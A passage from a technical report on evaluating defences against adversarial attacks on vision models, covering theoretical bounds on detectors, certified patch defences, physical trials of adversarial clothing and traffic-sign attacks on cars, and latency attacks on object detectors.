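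The full-knowledge test is the right one for the traffic-sign reader because its threat model allows the attacker to buy and dismantle the same car. The developer already has everything needed to run the test, and the result stays valid if a secret leaks. A fixed-attack result can still go into the assurance case as evidence about uninformed attackers, provided the case also covers what happens once someone has studied the detector. Only one person has to do this, because anyone with a printer can then copy the resulting sticker.

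## What can be proved about detection

The bypass rates in those tests are only lower bounds, but a proof can cover every attack of a stated kind, including ones nobody has invented yet. Theorists have proved both a limit on how well any detector can do against small changes and guarantees for particular detectors.

### Rejection can at best double the budget

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, treats the classifier and its detector as a single system that outputs either a label or a rejection, written ⊥. For a plain classifier $f$, the robust risk at distance $\varepsilon$ is 100% minus its robust accuracy:

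$$R^{\varepsilon}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat x)\le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(\hat x)\neq y\}\Big]$$

For a system that can reject, the definition is

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\mathrm{rej}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat x)\le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y \ \text{ or } \ f(\hat x)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\Big]$$

Rejecting an altered image counts as a success, but rejecting a clean one counts as an error, because otherwise a system that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Suppose a system mislabels or rejects 40 of 1,000 clean images, and an attacker can alter 60 of the others so that the system accepts them with the wrong label. Its robust risk is 10%, so its robust accuracy with rejection is 90%.

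The theorem turns any such system into a classifier that never rejects. If the system has robust accuracy of 90% with rejection at 8/255, the new classifier has robust accuracy of at least 90% without rejection at 4/255. It works as follows:

1. Run the original system on the received image. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within 4/255 of the received one for an image that the system accepts, and output that image's label.

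To see why this works, suppose the original system is safe at 8/255 on some image, and an attacker changes that image by up to 4/255. If the system accepts the altered image, the label is right, because 4/255 is within the safe distance. If the system rejects it, the search will find an accepted image, since the clean original is within 4/255 and the system accepts it. The search may find a different accepted image first, but that image is at most 4/255 from the altered one and so, by the triangle inequality, at most 8/255 from the original. The system is safe at that distance, so this label is right too.

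Engineers use the same idea to correct errors in data transmission. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because neither 001 nor 011 is a valid message. The receiver can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message. A code can correct half as many errors as it can detect.

The search makes the new classifier impractical. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, each stored at one of 256 levels. Up to nine of those levels lie within 4/255 of each value, which gives up to about $10^{2931}$ candidates. A gradient search would be much faster but could miss the accepted images.

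Tramèr also proves the converse. Take a classifier that is robust at 4/255, and reject any image that has a differently labelled image within 4/255 of it. Suppose an attacker moves a robustly classified image by up to 8/255 and gets a wrong label accepted. Then every image within 4/255 of the attacked one must have that wrong label. The midpoint between the attacked image and the original is within 4/255 of both, so the original has a mislabelled neighbour within 4/255, which contradicts the assumption that it was robustly classified. (The theorem is stated for any measure of distance, but this step needs a midpoint. L2 and L∞ both provide one.)

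With unlimited computation, a system that can reject inputs can protect a given share of images against changes twice as large as a plain classifier can. This factor of two is the reason for the "nearly" in the paper's title. The added protection comes with lower accuracy on clean images. If the classifier's robust accuracy is 79%, the detector built from it accepts and correctly labels only 79% of clean images, even if the classifier alone would label many more correctly.

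### Checking fourteen published claims

The theorem gives a quick way to check whether a detector's results are plausible. Tramèr compares two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10: a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a system with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 that can also reject inputs. The first would have been surprising, because the best published classifier, from 2021 and trained without extra data, reached about 79%. By the theorem, the second claim implies the first if we ignore the computation needed, even though it sounds more modest.

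Most papers on detectors don't report robust risk with rejection. Tramèr therefore bounded it by adding up the errors they do report:

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\mathrm{rej}} \le \mathrm{FPR} + \mathrm{FNR} + R$$

Here FNR is the share of attacks missed and $R$ is the classifier's error rate on clean images. For example, a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues (2021) had a false-positive rate of up to 20%, missed up to 19% of attacks limited to an L2 distance of 4.0, and protected a classifier with 5% clean error. The bound is 44%, so the claimed robust accuracy is at least 56%. This implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2.0, whereas the best known classifier reached 10%.

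Of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr checked this way, 12 implied a classifier more robust than the best available. For feature squeezing on ImageNet, the figures were 67% against 54% for the comparison classifier. Some gaps were small, such as 43% against 36% or 7% against 5%, so not all 12 results were far beyond the state of the art. Others were huge. One claim for handwritten digits covered changes larger than the average distance from an image to the nearest image of a different digit. With changes that large, an attacker could often replace a 3 with a real image of a 7, which no detector could reasonably flag.

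These implausible results arose mainly because most of the tests used fixed attacks, and their developers treated the results as if they held for every attack. Later adaptive attacks did break many of the detectors.

Failing the check is a reason to doubt a detector's reported robustness, but passing it doesn't show that the detector is robust. The layer-comparison detector of Yun and colleagues wrongly accepted 0.7% of images under fixed PGD. Its false-positive rate was 5%, and the classifier gets roughly 7.5% of clean images wrong. These three rates add up to 13.2%, so the implied classifier would have about 87% robust accuracy at 4/255, well above the best classifier's 79%. Using the detector's worst fixed result instead, 12.4% under FGSM, lowers the implied accuracy to about 75%, which looks plausible. Yet the informed attack got past the same detector on more than three quarters of images.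 Anyone who uses the check now needs a current figure for the best classifier, since the 79% dates from 2021.

Certified defences come with proofs, so their guarantees don't depend on the strength of the attacks used to test them, and their results closely fit the theorem's factor of two. One certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at a distance of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When both distances were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%.

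### Does the missing computation matter?

Tramèr argues that very robust classifiers are probably hard to build even with unlimited computing time, because robustness seems to be limited by data rather than computing power. This matters because the classifier in the theorem is too slow to use in practice. If slow, very robust classifiers were easy to build, a detector that implied one would not be surprising. Adversarially trained networks reach 100% robust accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training images and fall short only on new ones. Theorists have also constructed tasks in which robust classification needs more data than ordinary classification, however much computation is available. The theorem's classifier uses no more training data than the detector it is built from.

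A later result weakens this argument a little. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, compare a defender who must publish a fixed model with one who may also compute after seeing the attacker's inputs. They construct tasks on which the defender with this extra computation provably withstands attackers that defeat every fixed model with the same training budget. The extra computation is moderate, roughly the square root of the training budget.

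So, in principle, spending computation on each input can make a defence stronger. But the proof concerns generative tasks, where a question can have many valid answers, and it relies on several cryptographic assumptions. A stop sign has one correct label, and recognising it involves no cryptography. The result shows that the objection to Tramèr's argument is coherent, but gives little reason to think that it holds for photographs.

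For classification, Gluch and colleagues consider an attacker and a defender, one of whom has a computing budget less than about the square root of the other's. They prove that for any task learnable within such limits, there is either an attack that beats every such defender or a defence that holds against every such attacker, or both. The defence includes a rule for flagging inputs, so it is partly a detector. The theorem doesn't identify which exists for road signs, and its guarantees are weak. With one choice of constants, the defence may still get up to 54% of an attacker's inputs wrong. It may get even more wrong if it flags them at a rate that differs by one in a thousand from the rate for natural inputs.

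Tramèr's theorem also has limits unrelated to computation. It concerns the worst attack within a distance, so a detector that catches 99% of fixed attacks doesn't imply anything remarkable. The proof also needs a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it doesn't carry over to stickers measured by their size. If one copy of an image has a small sticker in the top left corner and another copy has one in the bottom right, each copy differs from the clean image by one patch, but the copies differ from each other in two separate places, and no single patch of twice the size covers both.

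### Why a small attack leaves a small margin

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, start from a property that every successful small attack must share. The margin of an image, $q(x)$, is the highest class score minus the second highest. If "stop" scores 9.1 and the runner-up, "yield", scores 6.8, the margin is 2.3. Moving the image by an L2 distance of $\varepsilon$ moves the list of scores by an L2 distance of at most $L\varepsilon$, where $L$ is the network's Lipschitz constant.

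Suppose a clean image $x$ has label $y$, and an attacker changes it into $\hat x$, which has label $j$. The margin is the gap to the runner-up, so it is no larger than the gap to any other class:

$$q(x) \le f_y(x) - f_j(x), \qquad q(\hat x) \le f_j(\hat x) - f_y(\hat x)$$

Adding these gives

$$q(x) + q(\hat x) \le \big[f_j(\hat x) - f_j(x)\big] - \big[f_y(\hat x) - f_y(x)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the change in the score for $j$ minus the change in the score for $y$. It is largest when the whole permitted movement goes into raising $j$ and lowering $y$ equally, by $L\varepsilon/\sqrt2$ each. Therefore

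$$q(\hat x) \le \sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon - q(x)$$

An attacker must reduce the clean image's margin to zero before the label changes, and only the rest of the perturbation budget can create a margin for the wrong label. With $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the two margins add up to at most 0.707, so if the clean image had a margin of 0.5, the attacked one has a margin of at most 0.207.

A deployed detector doesn't have the clean image, but margins are never negative, so every successful attack within the budget has a margin of at most 0.707. A detector that rejects every image with a margin of 0.707 or less therefore misses none of these attacks. The stop sign with a margin of 2.3 would pass. If the network had $L = 5$ instead, the threshold would be 3.54 and the detector would reject that sign.

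The catch is that this needs a valid value of $L$ for all inputs. For ordinary networks, the values that anyone can prove are so large that the detector would reject everything. SortNet, a network designed so that $L$ is 1, avoids this problem but restricts the architecture, which usually costs accuracy. On SortNet, Zhang and colleagues report that the rule caught every attack, as it must, and rejected 10.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 58.5% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. (Their discussion gives 35 to 41% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, but those are the rates for the approximate detectors described below.)

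They compare this with an older rule, which computes the distance within which the network's label provably can't change and rejects the image if that distance is below $\varepsilon$. The older rule rejected 86.0% of clean images at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The provable distance is $q/(\sqrt{2}L)$, where $q$ is the margin, so requiring it to be at least $\varepsilon$ is the same as requiring a margin of at least $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$. With the same network and constants, the two rules should reject the same images. The improvement must therefore come from a difference in the constants or the set-up, and until someone explains it, 86.0% is the safer figure to plan with.

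However, the detector can reject fewer clean images and remain sound if its threshold is halved, from 0.707 to 0.354. This change also connects the detector to Tramèr's factor of two. If a clean image has a margin above 0.354, any successful attack on it has a margin below 0.707 − 0.354, or about 0.353, so the detector rejects the attack. Every clean image that the detector accepts is therefore protected against attacks at the full distance of 0.5, although its label is only guaranteed not to change within 0.25.

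Images lose protection if the detector rejects them even when clean. An attack could turn a clean image with a margin of 0.2 into one with a margin of 0.5, which the detector would accept with the wrong label. For example, a faint stop sign that would have triggered the fallback could instead be accepted as a speed limit sign.

### Detectors for ordinary networks

Most deployed networks have no useful value of $L$, so Zhang and colleagues estimate one separately for each image. The simpler of their two detectors attacks the received image $z$ itself. It takes up to ten gradient steps, never moving farther than $\varepsilon$, and stops if the label changes. At the end point $z'$, it measures the margin of the original label, which is zero or negative if another label has caught up or overtaken it. The fall in the margin gives a local estimate $L'$:

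$$\sqrt{2}\,L'\varepsilon = q(z) - q(z')$$

The detector then rejects the image if

$$q(z) + q(z') \le \sqrt{2}\,L'\varepsilon$$

Substituting the first formula into the second removes $q(z)$ and leaves $q(z') \le 0$. So, by the published formulas, the detector rejects an image exactly when its own short attack changes the label or produces a tie. If the received image has a margin of 2.0, for example, the detector rejects it when the attack lowers the margin to −0.4 and accepts it when the attack lowers the margin only to 0.3.

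If somebody has altered an image by at most $\varepsilon$ to change its label, the clean original lies within $\varepsilon$ of the altered image and has a different label. A perfect search within that distance would always find the original or another image with a different label, so the detector would never miss an attack. Tramèr's converse uses the same kind of search at half the distance. A search of ten gradient steps is practical but can fail to find such an image, in which case the proof no longer applies.

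It also explains the false alarms, because the detector rejects every clean image whose label a short attack can change. Its false-positive rate therefore mostly measures how fragile the classifier is.

The second detector also climbs from the received image to a nearby point with a high margin, which Zhang and colleagues call a local centroid, and uses the distance to that point in its test. On CIFAR-10 its false-positive rate is within about one percentage point of the simpler detector's. These are its results with L2 attacks:

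| Classifier | ε | Attacks rejected | Clean images rejected | Attacks rejected and "certified" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 100% | 15.6% | 62.4% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 100% | 29.9% | 75.0% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 100% | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| VGG16 after adversarial training | 0.5 | 99.6% | 32.2% | not given |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.1 | 99.7% | 9.4% | 63.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.0 | 99.8% | 53.5% | 76.3% |
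| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.1 | 100% | 3.6% | 63.0% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 1.0 | 99.3% | 26.6% | 77.5% |

VGG16 and ResNet-50 are conventional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer. Most of the attacks used BIM, an early multi-step version of FGSM. On the ordinary VGG16, both detectors also rejected every PGD attack and 98.8% to 100% of FGSM and C&W attacks. According to the paper's summary, 62 to 82% of attacks on this network were both rejected and formally certified, though one setting of the simpler detector reached 83.4%.

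The best result in the table, for ViT-B/16 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, compares well with A²D, an existing detector that caught 89.5% of attacks and rejected 11.2% of clean images. But an L2 budget of 0.1 is tiny. It allows an attacker to change about 650 of an image's 150,528 values by one brightness step each. The common L∞ limit of 8/255 allows an L2 distance of about 12, roughly 120 times as much. At $\varepsilon = 1.0$, the new detector still caught more attacks than A²D but rejected 26.6% of clean images, compared with A²D's 11.2%.

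On VGG16 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the detector rejects 93.6% of clean images, which makes it useless in practice despite its perfect detection rate. Adversarial training cuts the clean rejections to 32.2% because it makes labels harder to change. But it also requires retraining the classifier, and one of the detector's main attractions is that it works on an existing classifier as is.

On ImageNet, the simpler detector is about 20 times faster than randomized smoothing, and the other is about 9 times faster. They still take 190 and 420 milliseconds per image on a V100, a data-centre graphics processor. A camera that takes 30 frames a second leaves about 33 milliseconds for each frame, and Zhang and colleagues put the time available in a self-driving car at tens of milliseconds.

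### A certificate nobody can check on the road

The last column of the table sounds like a guarantee for most attacks, but it means something weaker. For each attack in the experiment, Zhang and colleagues worked out the smallest Lipschitz constant consistent with the change from the clean image to the attacked one. For the simpler detector it is

$$L^* = \frac{q(\hat x) + q(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,\lVert \hat x - x\rVert}$$

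They count the attack as certified if the detector's estimate $L'$ is at least $L^*$, because they can then prove that the detector rejects it. (The second detector has a similar condition that uses the local centroid.) Calculating $L^*$ requires the clean image $x$, which a tester has but a car approaching a sign with stickers on it doesn't. So the per-image certificate can't be checked at run time.

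Even in the laboratory, the certificate only proves that the detector rejects an image, which the tester can see by running the detector. The 62 to 83% is the share of known attacks whose rejection the theory explains, and it does not limit how often the detector will miss new attacks. By contrast, the test with a known $L$ needs only the margin of the received image, so a deployed system can apply it, and its guarantee covers every attack within the budget.

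Under an informed attack, the certified share was only loosely related to protection. Zhang and colleagues built an attack that searched for the wrong label with the largest margin it could reach. On CIFAR-10, the certified share fell to between 3% and 30.5%, but both detectors still rejected every attack. A stronger search for $L'$ raised the share to between 67.5% and 99.5%, but it required more computation and caused some extra false alarms.

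On ImageNet, the simpler detector caught between 87.4% and 98.8% of these attacks, and the other caught between 97.2% and 99.6%. At worst, attackers changed the label and escaped rejection on 2.8% of images. These results are much better than those of the light detectors in the earlier adaptive tests, but the attack budgets were far smaller, and at the larger of these budgets the detectors rejected many more clean images.

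The attack also didn't directly target what the detector checks. A large margin makes the label harder to change, but the surest way to evade the simpler detector is to find an image whose label its ten gradient steps fail to change. An attacker could search for one by simulating those steps and altering the image to make them fail. Until someone tries this, the ImageNet figures are best read as lower bounds on evasion, like other adaptive results.

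### No missed attacks or no false alarms

A detection guarantee can rule out either missed attacks or false alarms. The test with a known $L$ is guaranteed to miss no attack within the budget, but it may raise any number of false alarms. The opposite guarantee is that every alarm is true, but it allows any number of missed attacks. A detector can trivially satisfy the first guarantee by rejecting every input and the second by rejecting none, so either guarantee means little without a measured rate for the other error.

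Zhang and colleagues say that an earlier method, CTT (Shumailov and colleagues, 2020), guarantees that its alarms are true. But in their own comparison, CTT flagged between 1.1% and 6.4% of clean images, so the guarantee can't have been absolute in that set-up. At one small budget on CIFAR-10, CTT caught only 16.6% to 24.3% of PGD attacks, while the local-centroid detector caught all of them with a false-positive rate of 3%.

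The more useful guarantee depends on what happens after an alarm. A guard at an access gate can check a badge again, so the gate's owner would rather have false alarms than admit an intruder. If a service closes accounts for suspected attacks, each false alarm does serious harm, so its operator would want proof that the alarms are true. A car needs some of both guarantees, because a missed attack can cause a crash and constant fallbacks after false alarms make the classifier pointless.

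### Guarantees against stickers

Neither the L2 nor the L∞ norm suits sticker attacks, but researchers have developed separate proofs for patches. These proofs assume that the attacker can put anything inside one region of limited size, anywhere in the image, and can't change the rest.

The basic method hides parts of the image with a set of masks, chosen so that at least one mask completely covers the patch wherever it lies. The detector classifies the whole image and every masked copy, and raises a warning unless all the labels agree. Suppose a clean image of a stop sign passes, so every masked copy gets the label "stop". An attacker then adds a patch that makes the classifier label the whole image "speed limit 80". The copy whose mask covers the patch is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so its label is still "stop". The labels disagree, so the detector raises a warning.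 The argument doesn't depend on what is printed on the patch or how much the attacker knows.

With this method, an attacker can still trigger a warning at will by adding a patch that changes the label of just one copy. In the traffic-sign reader, this would force the system to fall back to the map. *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by running two defences, each designed to recover the correct label, and raising a warning when they disagree.

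One of the two defences applies masks in two rounds, and the other classifies many small pieces of the image and takes a majority vote. If all five pieces of an image are classified as "stop" and a patch can touch at most two of them, "stop" still gets at least three of the five votes. When both defences provably recover the same label whatever the patch, no patch can change the label or cause a warning. Zhou and colleagues call such an image certifiably unwavering.

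Certified detection is a weaker certificate, which requires only that any patch that changes the label also triggers a warning. CrossCert provides this certificate by listing, for each of two defences, the patch positions and wrong labels that could fool it. If the lists share no entry, no patch can make both defences give the same wrong label without a warning.

On ImageNet, with patches covering up to 2% of the image (a square about 32 pixels wide in an image of 224 by 224), CrossCert labeled 81.79% of clean images correctly. For 63.15% of all images, the label was correct and detection was certified, and for 39.52% the label was correct and unwavering. ViP, a detector that uses masks alone, certified detection for 73.98%, so protecting against forced warnings reduces coverage somewhat. CrossCert's accuracy on clean images includes any correctly labeled images that triggered a warning,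 and based on these figures alone, its false-positive rate could be anywhere between zero and about 60%.

These certificates are also computed for clean test images, and there is no way to check whether an image from a deployed camera is clean. But they are more useful in an assurance case than the per-image Lipschitz certificates, because they cover every patch on each test image, while the Lipschitz certificates cover only attacks the testers had already made. If the test images are a random sample from the operating conditions, the 63.15% figure is an estimate of how often a new image will be correctly labelled and protected against every patch of that size.

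The share might be higher for a traffic-sign reader, which has fewer classes to confuse. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, CrossCert certified detection for 91.57% of images and unwavering labels for 67.73%, with patches covering up to 2.4% of the image. But these proofs cover only one patch, and the assurance case in the earlier example allows an attacker to use several stickers. Even a single sticker can exceed the size limit if the car crops the image closely around the sign, because a sticker on a tenth of the sign would cover far more than 2% of the cropped image.

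## Physical trials and studies of systems in use

The patch certificates apply only to a single patch covering up to about 2% of an image, but anyone with a printer can cover a whole sign or person. Printed attacks are difficult, though, because they have to work through a lens, in whatever light there is, and from every position the camera passes through.

### From an image file to a street

A digital attacker can set every pixel value exactly and has to fool the model once, whereas a physical attacker controls only an object that a camera then photographs. A car at 30 mph covers the last 50 metres to a stop sign in about 3.7 seconds. In that time, a camera taking 30 frames a second photographs the sign about 110 times, each time larger and from a slightly different angle. Fabric folds, printers can't reproduce every colour, and a passing cloud can change brightness by far more than 8/255.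 Faint perturbations rarely work under these conditions, so physical attackers mostly use a clearly visible pattern, which they design on a computer to work on average over many simulated angles, distances and types of lighting.

Researchers use the word "physical" loosely. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 attacks on visual perception and labels 14 of them physical. It gives real-world data as the test material for only four of the 14, only a driving simulator or game engine for another four, and mainly existing images for the remaining six. Some of the attack papers also tested printed objects outdoors, so the list somewhat understates the physical evidence.

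### Nine defences and one set of clothes

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct physical test of defences. The model under attack was Faster R-CNN, an object detector that draws a box around each person it finds. The object detector here is the model being protected, not a runtime detector. The researchers printed patterns on fabric, had it sewn into shirts and trousers, and filmed two people wearing the clothes as they turned in a full circle four metres from the camera. An attack succeeded on a frame if the model drew no confident box that matched the person reasonably well.

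They made four outfits. The first targeted the undefended model, the second and third each targeted a single defended model, and the fourth targeted three models at once: the undefended one, an adversarially trained one, and one protected by a method called FNC. The table gives the share of frames in which the first and fourth outfits hid the wearer.

| Defence | What it does | Outfit for the undefended model | Outfit for three models |
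|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | Trains the model on faintly altered images | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| IDBD | Filters regions with unusually dense detail | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| UDF | Adds a frame trained to counter patches | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| LGS | Suppresses regions with sharp changes in brightness | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| Jedi | Finds patches by their dense detail and paints over them | 78.9% | 87.5% |
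| APE | Finds patches by their effect inside the model and weakens it | 92.2% | 94.5% |
| SAC | Finds patches with a trained network and removes them | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| NAPGuard | Finds patches with a trained network | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| FNC | Caps unusually strong signals inside the model | 95.3% | 98.4% |

The two trained patch detectors, SAC and NAPGuard, gave exactly the same results as no defence on all four outfits, so they apparently didn't change the outcome of any frame. Nobody had designed the outfits to evade them. Both detectors look for a patch on a person, and a full outfit probably doesn't resemble a patch. Size also matters for other defences. In a digital test, making a patch 1.5 times as wide and high cancelled the benefit of FNC against an attacker who knew about the defence.

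Adversarial training did best but failed against an outfit made specifically for the adversarially trained model, which fits the digital adaptive tests. The first outfit hid the wearer from this model in 5.5% of frames, and the second did so in 76.6%.

Some of the differences in the table are too small to mean much. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/128, so the test probably used 128 frames for each outfit, and FNC's apparent harm (98.4% against 96.1%) comes to three frames. Neighbouring frames of the same two people are also far from independent. The team reported no physical results for ordinary clothes, so the table doesn't show how many frames each defended model misses without an attack. SAC did nothing against the attack, and in a digital test with harmless random patterns on the clothes, it lowered the model's average precision (a score out of 100 for how well it finds people) from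 88.5 to 48.5.

Results varied considerably with viewing angle and distance. The defences did best when the wearer stood side-on, probably because the camera then saw less of the pattern. From the front, the outfit for three models succeeded in more than 80% of frames against every defence. LGS and UDF improved markedly beyond six metres, but no defence brought the attack success rate below 20% at any distance. Digital results did not reliably predict which defence would do best on real fabric. Jedi scored highest against this outfit in simulation but came fifth of nine in the physical test.

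These are rates per frame, and a security camera records many frames. If a camera had ten independent views of the wearer and one detection was enough to raise an alarm, an attack that succeeded in 64.8% of views would hide the wearer only about 1.3% of the time, while one that succeeded in 96.1% would do so 67% of the time. Real views aren't independent, and someone who keeps facing the camera has a better chance of staying hidden than this calculation suggests. But a system that uses information from earlier frames can be much harder to fool than the model inside it.

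### Thirty attacks on four cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. But early tests of this kind each covered only one car model, and it wasn't clear how far their results applied to other models.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from model years 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the US. They recreated three published attacks that hide a sign from the vision model, and built a version of each with each of two surrogate models. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits (one did both), which made 30 combinations of attack version, car and sign. The team drove each car past each altered sign three times, at 5 mph on the roof of a car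 park in bright afternoon sun. No map lists signs there, so map data can't have helped the cars.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. In the other two it worked all three times, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% on unfamiliar models in the original papers. The original rates also didn't predict which attacks would work. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while one with a reported rate of only 18.9% was one of the two that worked.

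This is good evidence that a published attack, downloaded and printed, will usually fail on a given car. It is weaker evidence about the threat model in the traffic-sign case, where the attacker may own the same car. The 6.7% applies to someone who picks an attack at random and can't test it first. The owner of the vulnerable car could have tried all six versions on its stop-sign function and kept the two that worked. The researchers' whole test programme took a little over two hours per car, and one in four of the cars they tested was vulnerable. Three failures in a row also prove little about any single combination, since an attack that works 63% of the time would fail three times in a row in one case out of twenty.

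### What a remembered sign protects

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars kept a sign in memory until they had passed its position, whereas ordinary object tracking drops an object within about three seconds. The researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. The three cars still responded as if the sign were there.

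With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed every time the car has a chance to recognise it. An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there has to succeed only once. Wang and colleagues split the approach into $m$ stretches, each just long enough for the car to recognise and store a sign. If $h_j$ is the chance of hiding the sign in stretch $j$ and $a_j$ the chance of making a fake one appear, then

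$$P(\text{hidden}) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} h_j, \qquad P(\text{fake accepted}) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - a_j)$$

If an attack has a 50% chance of working in each of five stretches of the approach, it has a 3% chance of hiding a sign in all five and a 97% chance of making a fake sign appear in at least one. Wang and colleagues applied these formulas to measured attacks. An attack that hid the stop sign from a known model in 56.8% of frames had a success rate of only 6.6% over the whole approach. For another team's pair of attacks on unfamiliar models, the formulas gave success rates of 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for faking one.

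The protection appears to be a side effect. A speed limit applies only after the car passes the sign, and a stop sign only until the car passes it, so the car needs a memory to display either at the right moment. That memory also makes fake signs more dangerous, which an engineer designing it as a defence would presumably have wanted to avoid.

Memory can't explain all 28 failed attacks, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks it faced. The only car that any attack fooled did have memory. Many of the attacks may have failed simply because the cars' models differ too much from the surrogates. The slow speed probably also helped the cars with memory. Over 50 metres, a car at 5 mph has about 22 seconds to recognise the sign once, compared with less than four at 30 mph.

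The study didn't cover the attack in this report's running example, in which stickers make a car read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The outcome of that attack depends on what the car does when it reads the same sign two different ways during one approach. If the car keeps the latest reading, the stickers only have to work at close range, where they look largest, but if it keeps the first, they have to work from far away. A developer knows which rule the car follows and can test at the relevant distance.

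### Attacks that slow the system down

Other attacks try to make the vision system too slow to be useful, even if its answers stay right. They usually target non-maximum suppression (NMS), the step in which an object detector compares the many overlapping boxes it has proposed for each object and keeps the best. Doubling the number of boxes can quadruple the work, so an attacker alters the image to make the detector propose thousands of boxes for objects that don't exist. Published papers report slowdowns of up to ten times.

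Monteuuis and colleagues (2025), in *Latency NMS Attacks*, doubted that latency attacks would cause slowdowns in a real deployment. They used their evaluation framework, EVADE, to test the four such attacks with public code on 15 models from the widely used YOLO family, with seven hardware platforms, three data sets and three defences. The attacks didn't produce the slowdowns reported in the original papers, and attacks built for one YOLO model didn't work on others. Patterns meant to work on any image failed on a different data set, even when both sets contained driving scenes. The team concluded that the attacks in their current form are "just fantasy".

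Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, accept much of this but interpret it more cautiously. The conclusion about hardware came partly from calculation. Monteuuis and colleagues timed NMS with artificial boxes and worked out how many an attack would need to use up a time allowance of 100 to 500 milliseconds. With NMS on a graphics processor, no attack could reach that number. On an ordinary processor, the result depended on the model. YOLOv5 passes at most 25,000 boxes to NMS, which was enough for a two-second delay, while YOLOv8 passes at most 8,000, which kept the delay under half a second. Even half a second may not be harmless, since a car at 30 mph travels 6.7 metres in that time.

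The remedy that appeared most effective in the study was a limit on how many boxes NMS outputs. Lowering it from 300 to 10 cut the number of boxes under attack from 152–300 to 6–8, close to the five in clean images. But as Gu and colleagues point out, the limit applies after NMS has run, so the lower count doesn't show that NMS ran any faster. A limit of ten would also make the detector miss objects in scenes that contain more than ten.

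Here, too, much of the protection comes from ordinary deployment settings, namely which chip runs NMS and how many boxes the model passes on. Engineers can change such settings for unrelated reasons, which would remove the protection. An assurance case that relies on one of these settings should therefore name it as a safety measure, so that nobody changes it without repeating the tests.

Tracking, too, can protect against some attacks and create an opening for others. A tracker follows each object from frame to frame, which smooths over occasional errors by the object detector. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attack had to fool the object detector more than 98% of the time before the tracker's output changed. But the tracker also keeps objects for a while after they disappear, and an attacker can fill it with false ones. If it keeps lost objects for 30 frames and accepts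 up to 300 new ones per frame, it could hold 9,000. On a small computer of the kind used in vehicles, one attack raised the average number of tracked objects from about 20 to almost 1,700 and the tracking time per frame from 3 to 140 milliseconds.

That attack also ruined the tracker's accuracy, so an operator probably wouldn't need a sensitive detector to notice it. Newer attacks are also hard to make both faint and effective. *TrackFlood* (2026) attacks trackers behind object detectors that don't use NMS. According to Gu and colleagues, at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255 it slowed one system by a factor of at most 1.47 and caused no missed deadlines. A system missed every deadline only when the limit was four times as high. Both tests were digital. Gu and colleagues also list attacks delivered with projectors or on a closed vehicle testbed, but none in their comparison was a full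 deployment on the road.

A runtime detector that checks only for wrong labels could miss a slowdown attack that doesn't change them. Timing the model and counting its bounding boxes would be simpler and more direct. The detector also takes up some of the available time, which makes it easier for an attack to push the system past its deadline.

### What attackers have been seen to do

All of these trials used attacks made by researchers. The best-known study of real attackers concerns phishing, the use of fake web pages to steal passwords. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues examined pages that a commercial detector had trouble classifying by their appearance. The attackers had used simple tricks, such as blurring, cropping or restyling a company's logo. The paper argues that real attackers generally prefer such low-effort methods to the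 optimised perturbations common in the research literature.

That matters when choosing a detector, because many detectors treat such changes as harmless. Yun and colleagues, for example, calibrated their layer-comparison detector on clean images that they had cropped, mirrored or covered in noise. A detector built this way might flag nearly every PGD attack but still accept a cropped logo, because it has learned to ignore cropping.

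The phishing study is several years old, and phishing differs from attacks on traffic signs. Attackers make money from phishing and can put up thousands of pages at almost no cost, and analysts can examine a copy of every page. The study's method is also somewhat more likely to find simple tricks, because an analyst can recognise a blurred logo by eye but would have no reason to look at a page if a faint perturbation had made the detector confident it was safe.

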